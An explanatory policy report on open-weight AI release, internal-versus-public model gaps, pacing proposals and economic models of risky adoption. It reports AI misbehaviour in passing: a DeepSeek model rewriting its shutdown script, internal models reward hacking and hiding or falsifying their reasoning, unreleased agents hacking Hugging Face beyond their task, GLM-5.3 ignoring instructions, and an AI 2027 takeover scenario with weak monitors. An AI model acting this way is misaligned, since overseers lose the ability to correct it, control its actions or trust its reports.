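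The signatories also defend open weights on safety grounds. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which some of AISI's own safety research requires. If a few companies control all the advanced models, a breach or hidden fault at one of them affects everyone who relies on it. Defenders also need models as good as the attackers'. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

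Many signatories have a commercial interest, because cloud companies and chipmakers earn money when customers run free models. The letter concedes that a developer cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic within days. He opposes a ban, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he doubts that wide access to powerful models helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to build. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI makes a similar point about hacking, saying that hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

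Amodei instead proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones, so it would gain if tests kept some rivals off the market. The example of vaccines is still a strong one, because a vaccine has to reach each person separately, while a software patch can reach millions of computers overnight. The balance between attack and defence therefore probably differs from field to field, which makes it hard to support a general claim that openness favours one side.

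### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. Suppose criminals using the best open model can break into 100 firms a year. Publishing a weaker model adds almost nothing, because they already have a better one. If a new model would let them break into 150, publishing it adds 50 break-ins a year. But if they could already break into 120 by jailbreaking a closed model, publishing the new model adds only 30.

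The reasoning that favours publishing an ordinary model is therefore also a reason for caution about a leading one. When a model is the best of any kind at some dangerous task, criminals have no substitute for it, so its release causes the whole increase in harm.

Calculations like this one can overlook price. A weaker model may still add risk if it is much cheaper. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make 38 attempts with it for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

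The harm can also build up over many releases. If ten releases in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the falling costs that Bernardi and colleagues described, but adds that the best model of the day costs more to train every year. A government can therefore track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But keeping a particular ability, such as designing a virus, from terrorists means watching more and more people as the cost of that ability falls.

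Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls have avoided this problem because a bomb still takes kilograms of enriched material.

She proposes instead making the most of the adaptation buffer, the delay before a frontier capability spreads. During that time, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. It could train the staff of power and water companies, build new security tools with the best models, or stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic.

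Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how slowly the defenders move. If open models match a closed one after L months, and the owners of a critical system need P months to patch it, the system is exposed for P minus L months, or not at all if P is smaller. This table gives the exposed time for three lags and three kinds of owner:

| Lag (L) | Software company, P = 1 month | Hospital, P = 9 months | Power plant, P = 18 months |
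|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| 7 months | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| 10 months | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The patching times are invented, but Project Glasswing showed that some owners take weeks and others far longer. A shorter lag matters a great deal to the hospital but not to the software company. The power plant is exposed in every case, so its owner would gain more from patching faster or installing defences that do not depend on patching.

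The table's figures also hold only if every owner starts work on the day the closed model appears. An owner who hears of the danger two months late is exposed for two months longer. This is why Toner wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities, so that defenders can start before the model exists. She also supports modest delays in publishing weights, which would increase L. If a stronger model appears every six months and the lag stays at six months, the power plant always has two batches of flaws that attackers can find and its owner has not yet patched.

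Toner cautions that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### How long the lag is

Estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. AISI and the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, have both measured it. The research group Epoch AI has done so repeatedly, and its *Open-weight models* collects the findings.

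| Published | Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| 2026 | CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General (average since January) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on those with secret questions, but only four to six on those with public questions. Public questions can end up in training data, so open models may look closer to the frontier than they are.

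Memorisation can distort hacking tests in the same way. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined, the model drew on code it had memorised in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so the effect on the gap between open and closed models is unclear.

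An official planning defences should probably assume a lag near the short end, because hurrying the work unnecessarily is better than leaving systems open to attack.

### Earlier alarms, and what has changed

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, objects that people have heard such warnings before. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written in the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he recalls that alarm about open models "came and went" when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023. He also thinks few attackers could afford to run an open model on the scale of Mythos Preview, which he roughly guesses would need about a hundred specialised chips costing $10,000 a day.

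Lambert admits that the threat to computer systems is far more tangible than the earlier fears. Open models usually take six to 18 months to catch up, a delay that he calls a "total blessing" and that Toner also values. Lambert opposes a general ban, which he thinks would end a country's influence over the technology, and wants people to measure particular abilities instead.

The measurements since April support the people who were worried. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview first finished it. Kimi K3 was still well behind the strongest American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5, and it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on a test of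 41 browser flaws. The two institutes published these results four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

GLM-5.3 got closer in August. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on those browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities. These are a competitor's tests, and they cover one narrow skill. GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 simulated attacks in Irregular's broader set, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

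Cost has proved a weaker barrier than Lambert expected, partly because GLM-5.3 does not need hardware on the scale he imagined. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's open code but had not yet sent them to users. For such flaws, the adaptation buffer is only the time between when a developer publishes a fix and when users install it.

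There is still little evidence of serious crimes involving open-weight models. Transformer wrote in December 2025 that there were few concrete examples of DeepSeek's models causing serious harm, though people had reported some cyberattacks. The 2026 results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 come from laboratories, so they show what the models can do, not how often criminals use them. The clearest harm so far comes from open image generators, which people use to make fake sexual pictures of others without their consent, as Lambert acknowledges.

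The shortage of known cases of misuse is weak evidence that open models are safe. A company that hosts a model can find misuse in its own records, but nobody keeps such records for downloaded copies, and a ransomware victim will rarely learn which model the attackers used. Publishing the weights makes it much harder to trace harms to their source, which people need to do to learn from how the models are used.

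### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a 12-page policy on when it will release weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes it as the first Chinese policy on frontier AI risks written specifically for open weights. DeepSeek still generally intends to publish weights, but it will now approve downloads and hosted use separately, so it could offer a model on its website without letting anyone download it.

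The company will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area it will compare the model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed models, and assign a level:

| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
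| L2 | Equal to or better than the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or better than the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. Exame (2026) describes the safety margin as the distance between that line and the risk that remains after protective measures. If DeepSeek cannot show a margin, it can delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities, according to Inc. Russia.

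Suppose a new model is mediocre overall but matches the best closed model in biology. An average score would hide this, but under the policy the model is at L3 for biology, so DeepSeek would need to show a safety margin before publishing the weights.

Before deciding whether to release a model for download, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that protect its website, since those filters do not come with the weights. About a week before the policy appeared, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of tests without the company's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

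The levels are a practical form of marginal risk, so a model's level can fall without the model becoming any safer. A DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 if Z.ai publishes a more dangerous model, or from L3 to L2 if closed models improve. Only the red lines stay fixed, and DeepSeek says these rest mainly on expert judgement, according to the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

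DeepSeek also runs its own safety tests, sets its own red lines and decides whether the safety margin is wide enough. It has its own ethics committee of at least seven members. The staff who test models must work independently of those who release them, but all of them work for DeepSeek. The company promises to publish a statement with each model listing the risks it assessed and its reasons for release, but not the full analysis behind a safety margin. Boeing's employees also did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, but a regulator could still ground the aircraft afterwards. No one can recall a published model, so outside checks have to come before release, as they did for Kimi K3.

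Other Chinese developers have also become more careful. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights to finish safety work, and Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced hacking abilities. These are exceptions to a poor record. An October analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

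If DeepSeek held back a model, customers who need to keep data on their own computers would lose access to it. They could turn to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot, but so could criminals. One company's restraint therefore gives defenders extra time only until a rival publishes an equally capable model, which is why Amodei argues that testing would have to be global and include China.

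## Models used only inside the labs: should public release come first?

DeepSeek's policy concerns who may download a model, but nobody outside the companies that trained the strongest models of late 2026 can use them at all. In 2024, OpenAI's technology chief said that the models in its labs were not far ahead of the free ones. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a lab uses itself and those the public can use.

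### The November dispute

Mills, a reporter at Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Another option was to offer outsiders narrow products for business, science or mathematics, without full access to the model. Business Today also describes this approach. Others thought the companies should stop training new models.

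They were worried about control. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety limits. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

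The sources are anonymous, and the report does not show how many employees hold each view. But public events support what they said about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to do for more than 150 years. Unreleased models have also done harm by hacking the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes these as cyberattacks beyond the agents' assigned task.

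"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. This is a good objection to keeping models internal, and it also applies to narrow products, which limit what customers can do with a model but not what the model does inside the company.

OpenAI had already halted work because of a danger inside its own systems. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In August it had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. So a lab can quickly interrupt work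 on an unreleased model, but OpenAI alone decided when to resume. An 11-day pause is also little evidence of whether a company would accept a six-month one while its rivals kept training.

### Why the dangerous step may come before release

The most developed argument against delaying release is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a July 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its author calls it unpolished and says more thought could change the conclusion. The essay is mainly about an AI takeover, either by a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) or by a model that serves a single person or a small group.

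It describes a cycle in which a lab trains a model and gives it to its own staff, and the model does AI research that produces a stronger successor. The lab then releases the successor to the public. If the successor has both the ability and the aim to take power, it does so. If not, the lab uses it to develop the next model.

The essay argues that testing a model just before release is too late to prevent a catastrophe, even one that happens after release, because the previous model, which did the research, has already determined the new model's goals. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 takes over its company's research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December the leaders of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

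A lab could in theory refuse to release the dangerous successor. According to the essay, this would probably fail, because the model might behave well in tests, outmanoeuvre the people deciding what to do with it, escape, or be stolen. It would also be so useful that competing companies and countries would push for its release.

This reasoning depends on how much of the research people have handed over to AI. Business Standard reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, but that no AI system yet improves itself fully on its own. While people choose what to train and check the results, a model that tried to pass on its goals would have to evade their oversight. That becomes easier as models write more code than anyone can read. The essay is therefore more persuasive about a lab that has automated its research than about the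 labs of 2026.

It also argues that a wide gap between labs' internal models and public ones leaves society unprepared. Governments and voters can't react to abilities they have never seen, a few people control the strongest tools, and outside safety researchers must use weaker ones. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model and 15 weeks before it released Fable 5 to the public.

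The author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. This view gives too little weight to ordinary crime. In February, defenders such as Mozilla had not yet used the model to fix flaws in their software, and an early release would have let criminals use it to find the same flaws.

### What the argument concedes

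The essay accepts that holding back the first models that could help someone cause mass deaths would probably reduce the danger in the short term. The effect over the next one to five years is less clear, because gradual release shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The essay also accepts that never releasing frontier models might be the best protection against misuse, because defenders would always have better tools than attackers. But that would take discipline and a great deal of money, and if someone later released a much stronger model, society would face the whole jump in capability at once.

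The author shares Amodei's worry about biology, but notes that refusing dangerous requests harms defenders less in biology than in hacking. A lab might therefore release a model early with strict limits on biology, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

According to the essay, the biggest downside of releasing a model is plausibly that it speeds up AI research. Rival developers can use the model in their own research or train on its answers, which also shrinks the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this downside, but gives no estimate.

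ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following the leaders therefore narrows the gap by about seven months. Some of that gain comes from published techniques and stolen secrets rather than public models, so early release would give away only part of it.

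The essay advises labs not to delay release unless they also slow development and internal use. A footnote goes further and recommends that labs release any model able to automate most AI research before they use it for that purpose. Some laws, however, make release more burdensome without slowing the lab's own use. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a risk report before they release a frontier model.

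### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). For a period after training a new frontier model, a lab could not use it to help develop a more capable one. Amodei rejects a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely.

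*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait, which could grow over time. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to better align the model with what its developers intend.

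The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the wait but wants to change when it begins. Two days later, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposed that no lab be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days.

How much time would these rules buy? The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, attacks the 14-day wait as hopelessly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of each length add up as follows:

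| Rule | Length of wait | Wait begins | Total over six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | After training | 12 weeks |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | After training | 12 to 18 months |
| Patel's amendment | 90 days | At public release | 18 months, plus the time to prepare each release |

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Only the longer waits add up to nearly that much time. Even these totals are upper limits, because a lab could keep improving its methods with the previous model during each wait.

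Outsiders also can't tell whether a lab is following the rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the postponed pretraining. The 14-day wait exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and the company decides what falls under those headings. If researchers used the new model to find out why it makes mistakes in long tasks, for example, the work could make it safer and would also make the next model more capable.

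### Why Patel wants release to come first

Patel expects the gap between the models labs use internally and those they release to widen unless a rule prevents it. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers, customer interfaces and secure connections to cloud providers, and then train the model on tasks that matter little for AI research, such as designing slides. New models may also become unpopular once they begin replacing office workers. The reward for selling access also shrinks compared with the reward for reaching superintelligence first.

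He cites a leaked letter in which the investment fund Situational Awareness estimates that Anthropic accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. A delay in public release matters more when research is faster. If AI doubles the speed of progress, a public model three months behind lacks advances that would once have taken six months.

The gap has not yet stopped companies from releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, although Tech Trenches notes that the company is holding back general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers improve. Labs still need customers to help pay for their computers, but it is uncertain how long that need will outweigh the costs Patel describes.

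His main argument is that if a company does not trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less to build the next generation of AI. He compares the company to an owner who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. In his view, the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.

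This is true of misalignment but not of misuse. A perfectly obedient model would still be dangerous in public if it obeyed a terrorist who had found a jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's own engineers are unlikely to ask it for a virus. So a lab could reasonably decide that a model is safe for a few hundred monitored employees but not for a hundred million strangers. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user building a weapon can't be trusted to catch a swarm of AI agents sabotaging their successors. This is a fair warning about monitors, but misuse and misalignment are still different dangers.

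### What three quiet months would show

Public use finds flaws that testers miss, as when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence of safety. If a model causes no serious harm in 30 million conversations, the true rate is below about one in 10 million with 95 per cent confidence, by a standard statistical rule. But the rule applies only to conversations like those in the sample. A user who wants help with a letter gives the model no opportunity to tamper with a training run, whereas a model doing AI research may write the training code and prepare the data for its successor. AdamYedidia, whom Patel largely persuaded, remains unconvinced on this point in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026).

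Patel's exception makes the difficulty worse. He would let the public version refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up during the wait. The trial would then leave out the activity that the rule is meant to make safer. Sabotage might also look like an ordinary programming mistake, just as the heart attacks that Vioxx caused looked like ordinary heart attacks. Three months without a public incident would therefore be a poor reason to let a model into AI research, though an incident would be a good reason to keep it out.

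The amendment could still be worthwhile because it would let voters and governments see what the strongest models can do before a lab used them to build stronger ones. It would also slow that cycle, whatever the public trial revealed.

### How a lab could comply with a weaker model

Patel accepts safeguards on the public model. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos in its own AI research only if Fable were public. That case is fairly clear because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. A lab under competitive pressure could choose a less clear case by releasing a smaller model trained on the internal model's answers, setting a price few people would pay, or using classifiers that pass most difficult requests to an older model, as Fable 5's classifiers did in biology and chemistry.

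A workable law would therefore require the same weights in both versions and limit which requests the lab may block. An inspector could check the weights by comparing hashes, like those in Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, but would find it harder to judge whether a classifier blocks more than it needs to. A lab can also keep training a model after release, so the law would need to say how much extra training makes a new model and starts a new wait.

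### When release is the catastrophic step

If a model could help an ordinary person make a pandemic virus, and no safeguard reliably prevented it, releasing the model to start a 90-day clock would be reckless. It would also be reckless to release a model that could seize power if it had access to the whole internet. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that a model needs more ability to take over from inside a lab than after release, so for some models, release would make a takeover possible.

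Patel would let a lab keep such a model unreleased, but the lab could not use it in research on its successor until the model had adequate safeguards. The amendment would then act as a halt for any model that a company cannot make safe for the public, which may be its most valuable effect. The AI Futures essay suggests that some of these models may be too dangerous even to train.

A halt would be expensive, though, and a company could end it by declaring the model ready for release. Today a lab that delays a release loses sales. Under the amendment it would also lose time in the race to build the next model, giving it a stronger reason to judge its safeguards adequate. Labs would also have less reason to offer trusted access. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos Preview before any public version existed, and under Patel's rule each month of that head start would have delayed the model's use in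 AI research by a month.

The amendment would therefore need an outside body to decide when a model is safe enough to release. Even then, the company should offer the model only through its own computers, so that someone can still switch it off.

### Letting some outsiders in

Labs can narrow the gap without a public release by giving their strongest models to outside safety researchers, who could study how the models behave and use them in their own work on safeguards. In June, researchers outside the labs complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked some harmless experiments, so they need versions with fewer limits as well as earlier access. Wider access makes theft more likely, but a few dozen research groups are easier to vet than the public. The AI Futures essay argues that such limited access misses most of the benefits because it does little to make society aware of what AI can do.

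Embedded evaluators work inside a company, with access similar to an employee's. Amodei argues that they can check "nuts and bolts" practices, including whether a lab follows the rules it claims to follow. In October Anthropic gave such access to six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Embedded evaluators offer an answer to Tech Trenches' complaint, because someone other than the company could check whether staff kept a new model out of capability research for 14 days.

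METR has already made a finding that outsiders could not have made. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports METR's estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic removed so much data from the public version that sceptics could not judge how rigorous the work was. Some of them also attribute the faster progress to rapidly growing spending on computers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that the labs have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who finds a problem can report it but cannot order the company to stop.

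Labs can disclose what their internal models can do without giving anyone access to them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI published its base models' prediction scores and proposed using them to track progress and help set its pace. Outsiders can use such scores to judge how fast a lab is moving, but not which dangerous skills its models have acquired. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic was more specific, warning that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI. Companies have a strong reason to be truthful in such filings, because investors can sue over false statements.

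Reports written for safety regulators may be less candid. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy. Regular disclosures would have to cover specific skills, measured with tests that an evaluator inside the company had checked. The two labs showed in December that they could announce weaknesses in encryption without publishing the attacks. They could likewise announce that an internal model can break into well-defended networks, so that hospitals and power companies could start strengthening their systems before anyone outside the lab used the model.

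## Economic models of when to adopt a risky technology

A lab that waits 14 or 90 days before using a new model in its own research gains safety only if someone uses that time to learn or prepare something. Economists have studied the value of waiting since *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which analyzed when a government should allow building on wild land. If the government allows building now and later learns that the land was worth more wild, it cannot restore it, but if it waits, it can still allow building next year, when it may know more. Economists call the benefit of deciding later with better information "option value", and Arrow and Fisher's version of it "quasi-option value".

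OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives three conditions for option value: the future is uncertain, the decision cannot be reversed, and waiting brings information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) showed in *Quasi-Option Value* that an official who compares average gains as if nobody would ever learn more ignores option value and so leans too far towards building. But a large enough benefit can justify an irreversible step. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forest is worth.

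### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. It has a one-in-ten chance of being harmful, in which case full use also does damage worth 60 per period. One period of use, even by a few people, reveals whether it is harmful, and if it is, the government then withdraws it.

Full use before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful has an expected value of 4 per period, which is the benefit of 10 minus a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 60. Full use after people know has an expected value of 9 per period, because the government will have withdrawn the technology in the one case in ten where it is harmful. A pilot with 10 per cent of users yields a tenth of 4, or 0.4, in the first period.

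| Choice in period one | If withdrawal ends the harm | If the harm recurs in period two |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 9 − 6 = 7 |
| 10 per cent pilot | 0.4 + 9 = 9.4 | 0.4 + 9 − 0.6 = 8.8 |
| Wait, with conclusive tests | 0 + 9 = 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

When withdrawing the technology ends the harm, full release is best because people benefit from the technology while they find out whether it is safe. Waiting while running tests gives the same information but no benefits in the first period. Waiting without learning is worst, since the government knows no more in the second period than in the first. Waiting with tests is worth 5 more than waiting without learning. This difference is the option value, a one-in-ten chance of avoiding a net loss of 50.

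The right-hand column assumes that the damage from period one happens again after withdrawal, as it might with a pollutant that stays in the soil. This lowers the expected value of full release by 6 and of the pilot by 0.6. Full release was only 4 ahead of testing, so it falls behind. If 40 of the 60 in damage recurred, full release, the pilot and testing would all have an expected value of 9. The last row stays at 4 only because the example ignores any harm after period two.

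The pilot is never the best choice when conclusive tests are available, but tests are rarely conclusive. If the harm recurs, tests that detect 96 per cent of harmful technologies are worth 8.8, the same as the pilot, and tests that detect 60 per cent are worth 7, the same as full release. So the choice depends on how long the harm lasts and how much people can learn without using the technology.

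### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors that have switched cannot go back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

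People learn about the danger as time passes, no matter how many sectors use the technology. In the paper's numerical example, they start out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

A sector should switch to a new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful, so the sectors where it is least dangerous should switch first. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent.

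A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because a disaster would do more damage, and because society loses little by waiting when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when the damage exceeds the benefits; if the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Adoption is slow partly because the model assumes that the new technology starts out no more productive than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that if it were twice as productive from the start, about a quarter of sectors should adopt it immediately in the slower-growing case, but only about 4 per cent in the faster-growing one. The 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations, not forecasts for AI.

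Unregulated firms adopt too early because they ignore damage that falls on others. Firms in the most dangerous sectors may even adopt first if they bear little of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector, but it would need detailed knowledge of the dangers. A simpler policy is a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bans it in high-risk ones until people are more confident that it is safe.

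### Learning through use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that learning depends on use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so that chance is zero if nobody uses it.

Being able to reverse adoption is a reason to adopt faster. With the numbers above, Gans's formula also gives 13 for full release. Without learning, full release would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below about 17 per cent. Learning raises that limit to about 29 per cent. At 20 per cent, the first period loses 2 on average, but the second gains 8 because the government will have withdrawn the technology if it proved harmful.

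Small pilots do much worse in this model. A 10 per cent pilot detects a harmful technology only one time in ten, so it is worth 4.9 instead of 9.4. How realistic this assumption is depends on the harm. A few cases would reveal that criminals use cloned voices, but a small rise in heart attacks, like the one Vioxx caused, shows up only among many users.

Gans also considers the case where society cannot reverse adoption. Society then keeps the benefits of a harmful technology as well as the damage, so full release is worth 8. The best choice is to release the technology to 90 per cent of users, which is worth 8.05. Irreversibility is a reason for some caution if the technology looks worthwhile on average, but some early use can still be justified if it looks slightly harmful on average, because that use might show that the technology is safe.

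Gans calls the alternative "lab learning" and accepts that it works for products such as medicines, which researchers can test before sale. He thinks it is less reliable when harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory test of a chatbot, for example, would not show how schools and pupils would adjust to it over several years.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, a figure he says he made up.

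Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption per person. A 1 per cent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so society should continue. At a 2 per cent risk, the loss is 12 per cent and society should stop at once.

People value a year of life more as they grow richer, so society should eventually stop using the technology even if the risk is only 1 per cent a year. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should continue for 40 years. People would then consume 55 times as much as today, but there would be a one-in-three chance that humanity had died out. If well-being instead has an upper limit, however high income rises, as in another common formula, society should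 stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that people should accept at each level of risk aversion. A level of 1 corresponds to the doubling rule, and at any higher level well-being has a ceiling.

| Dislike of risk | Growth of 10 per cent a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10 per cent and half the death rate |
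|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify a larger risk, because the gain and the potential loss are both in years of life. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which could justify a one-in-four chance of extinction.

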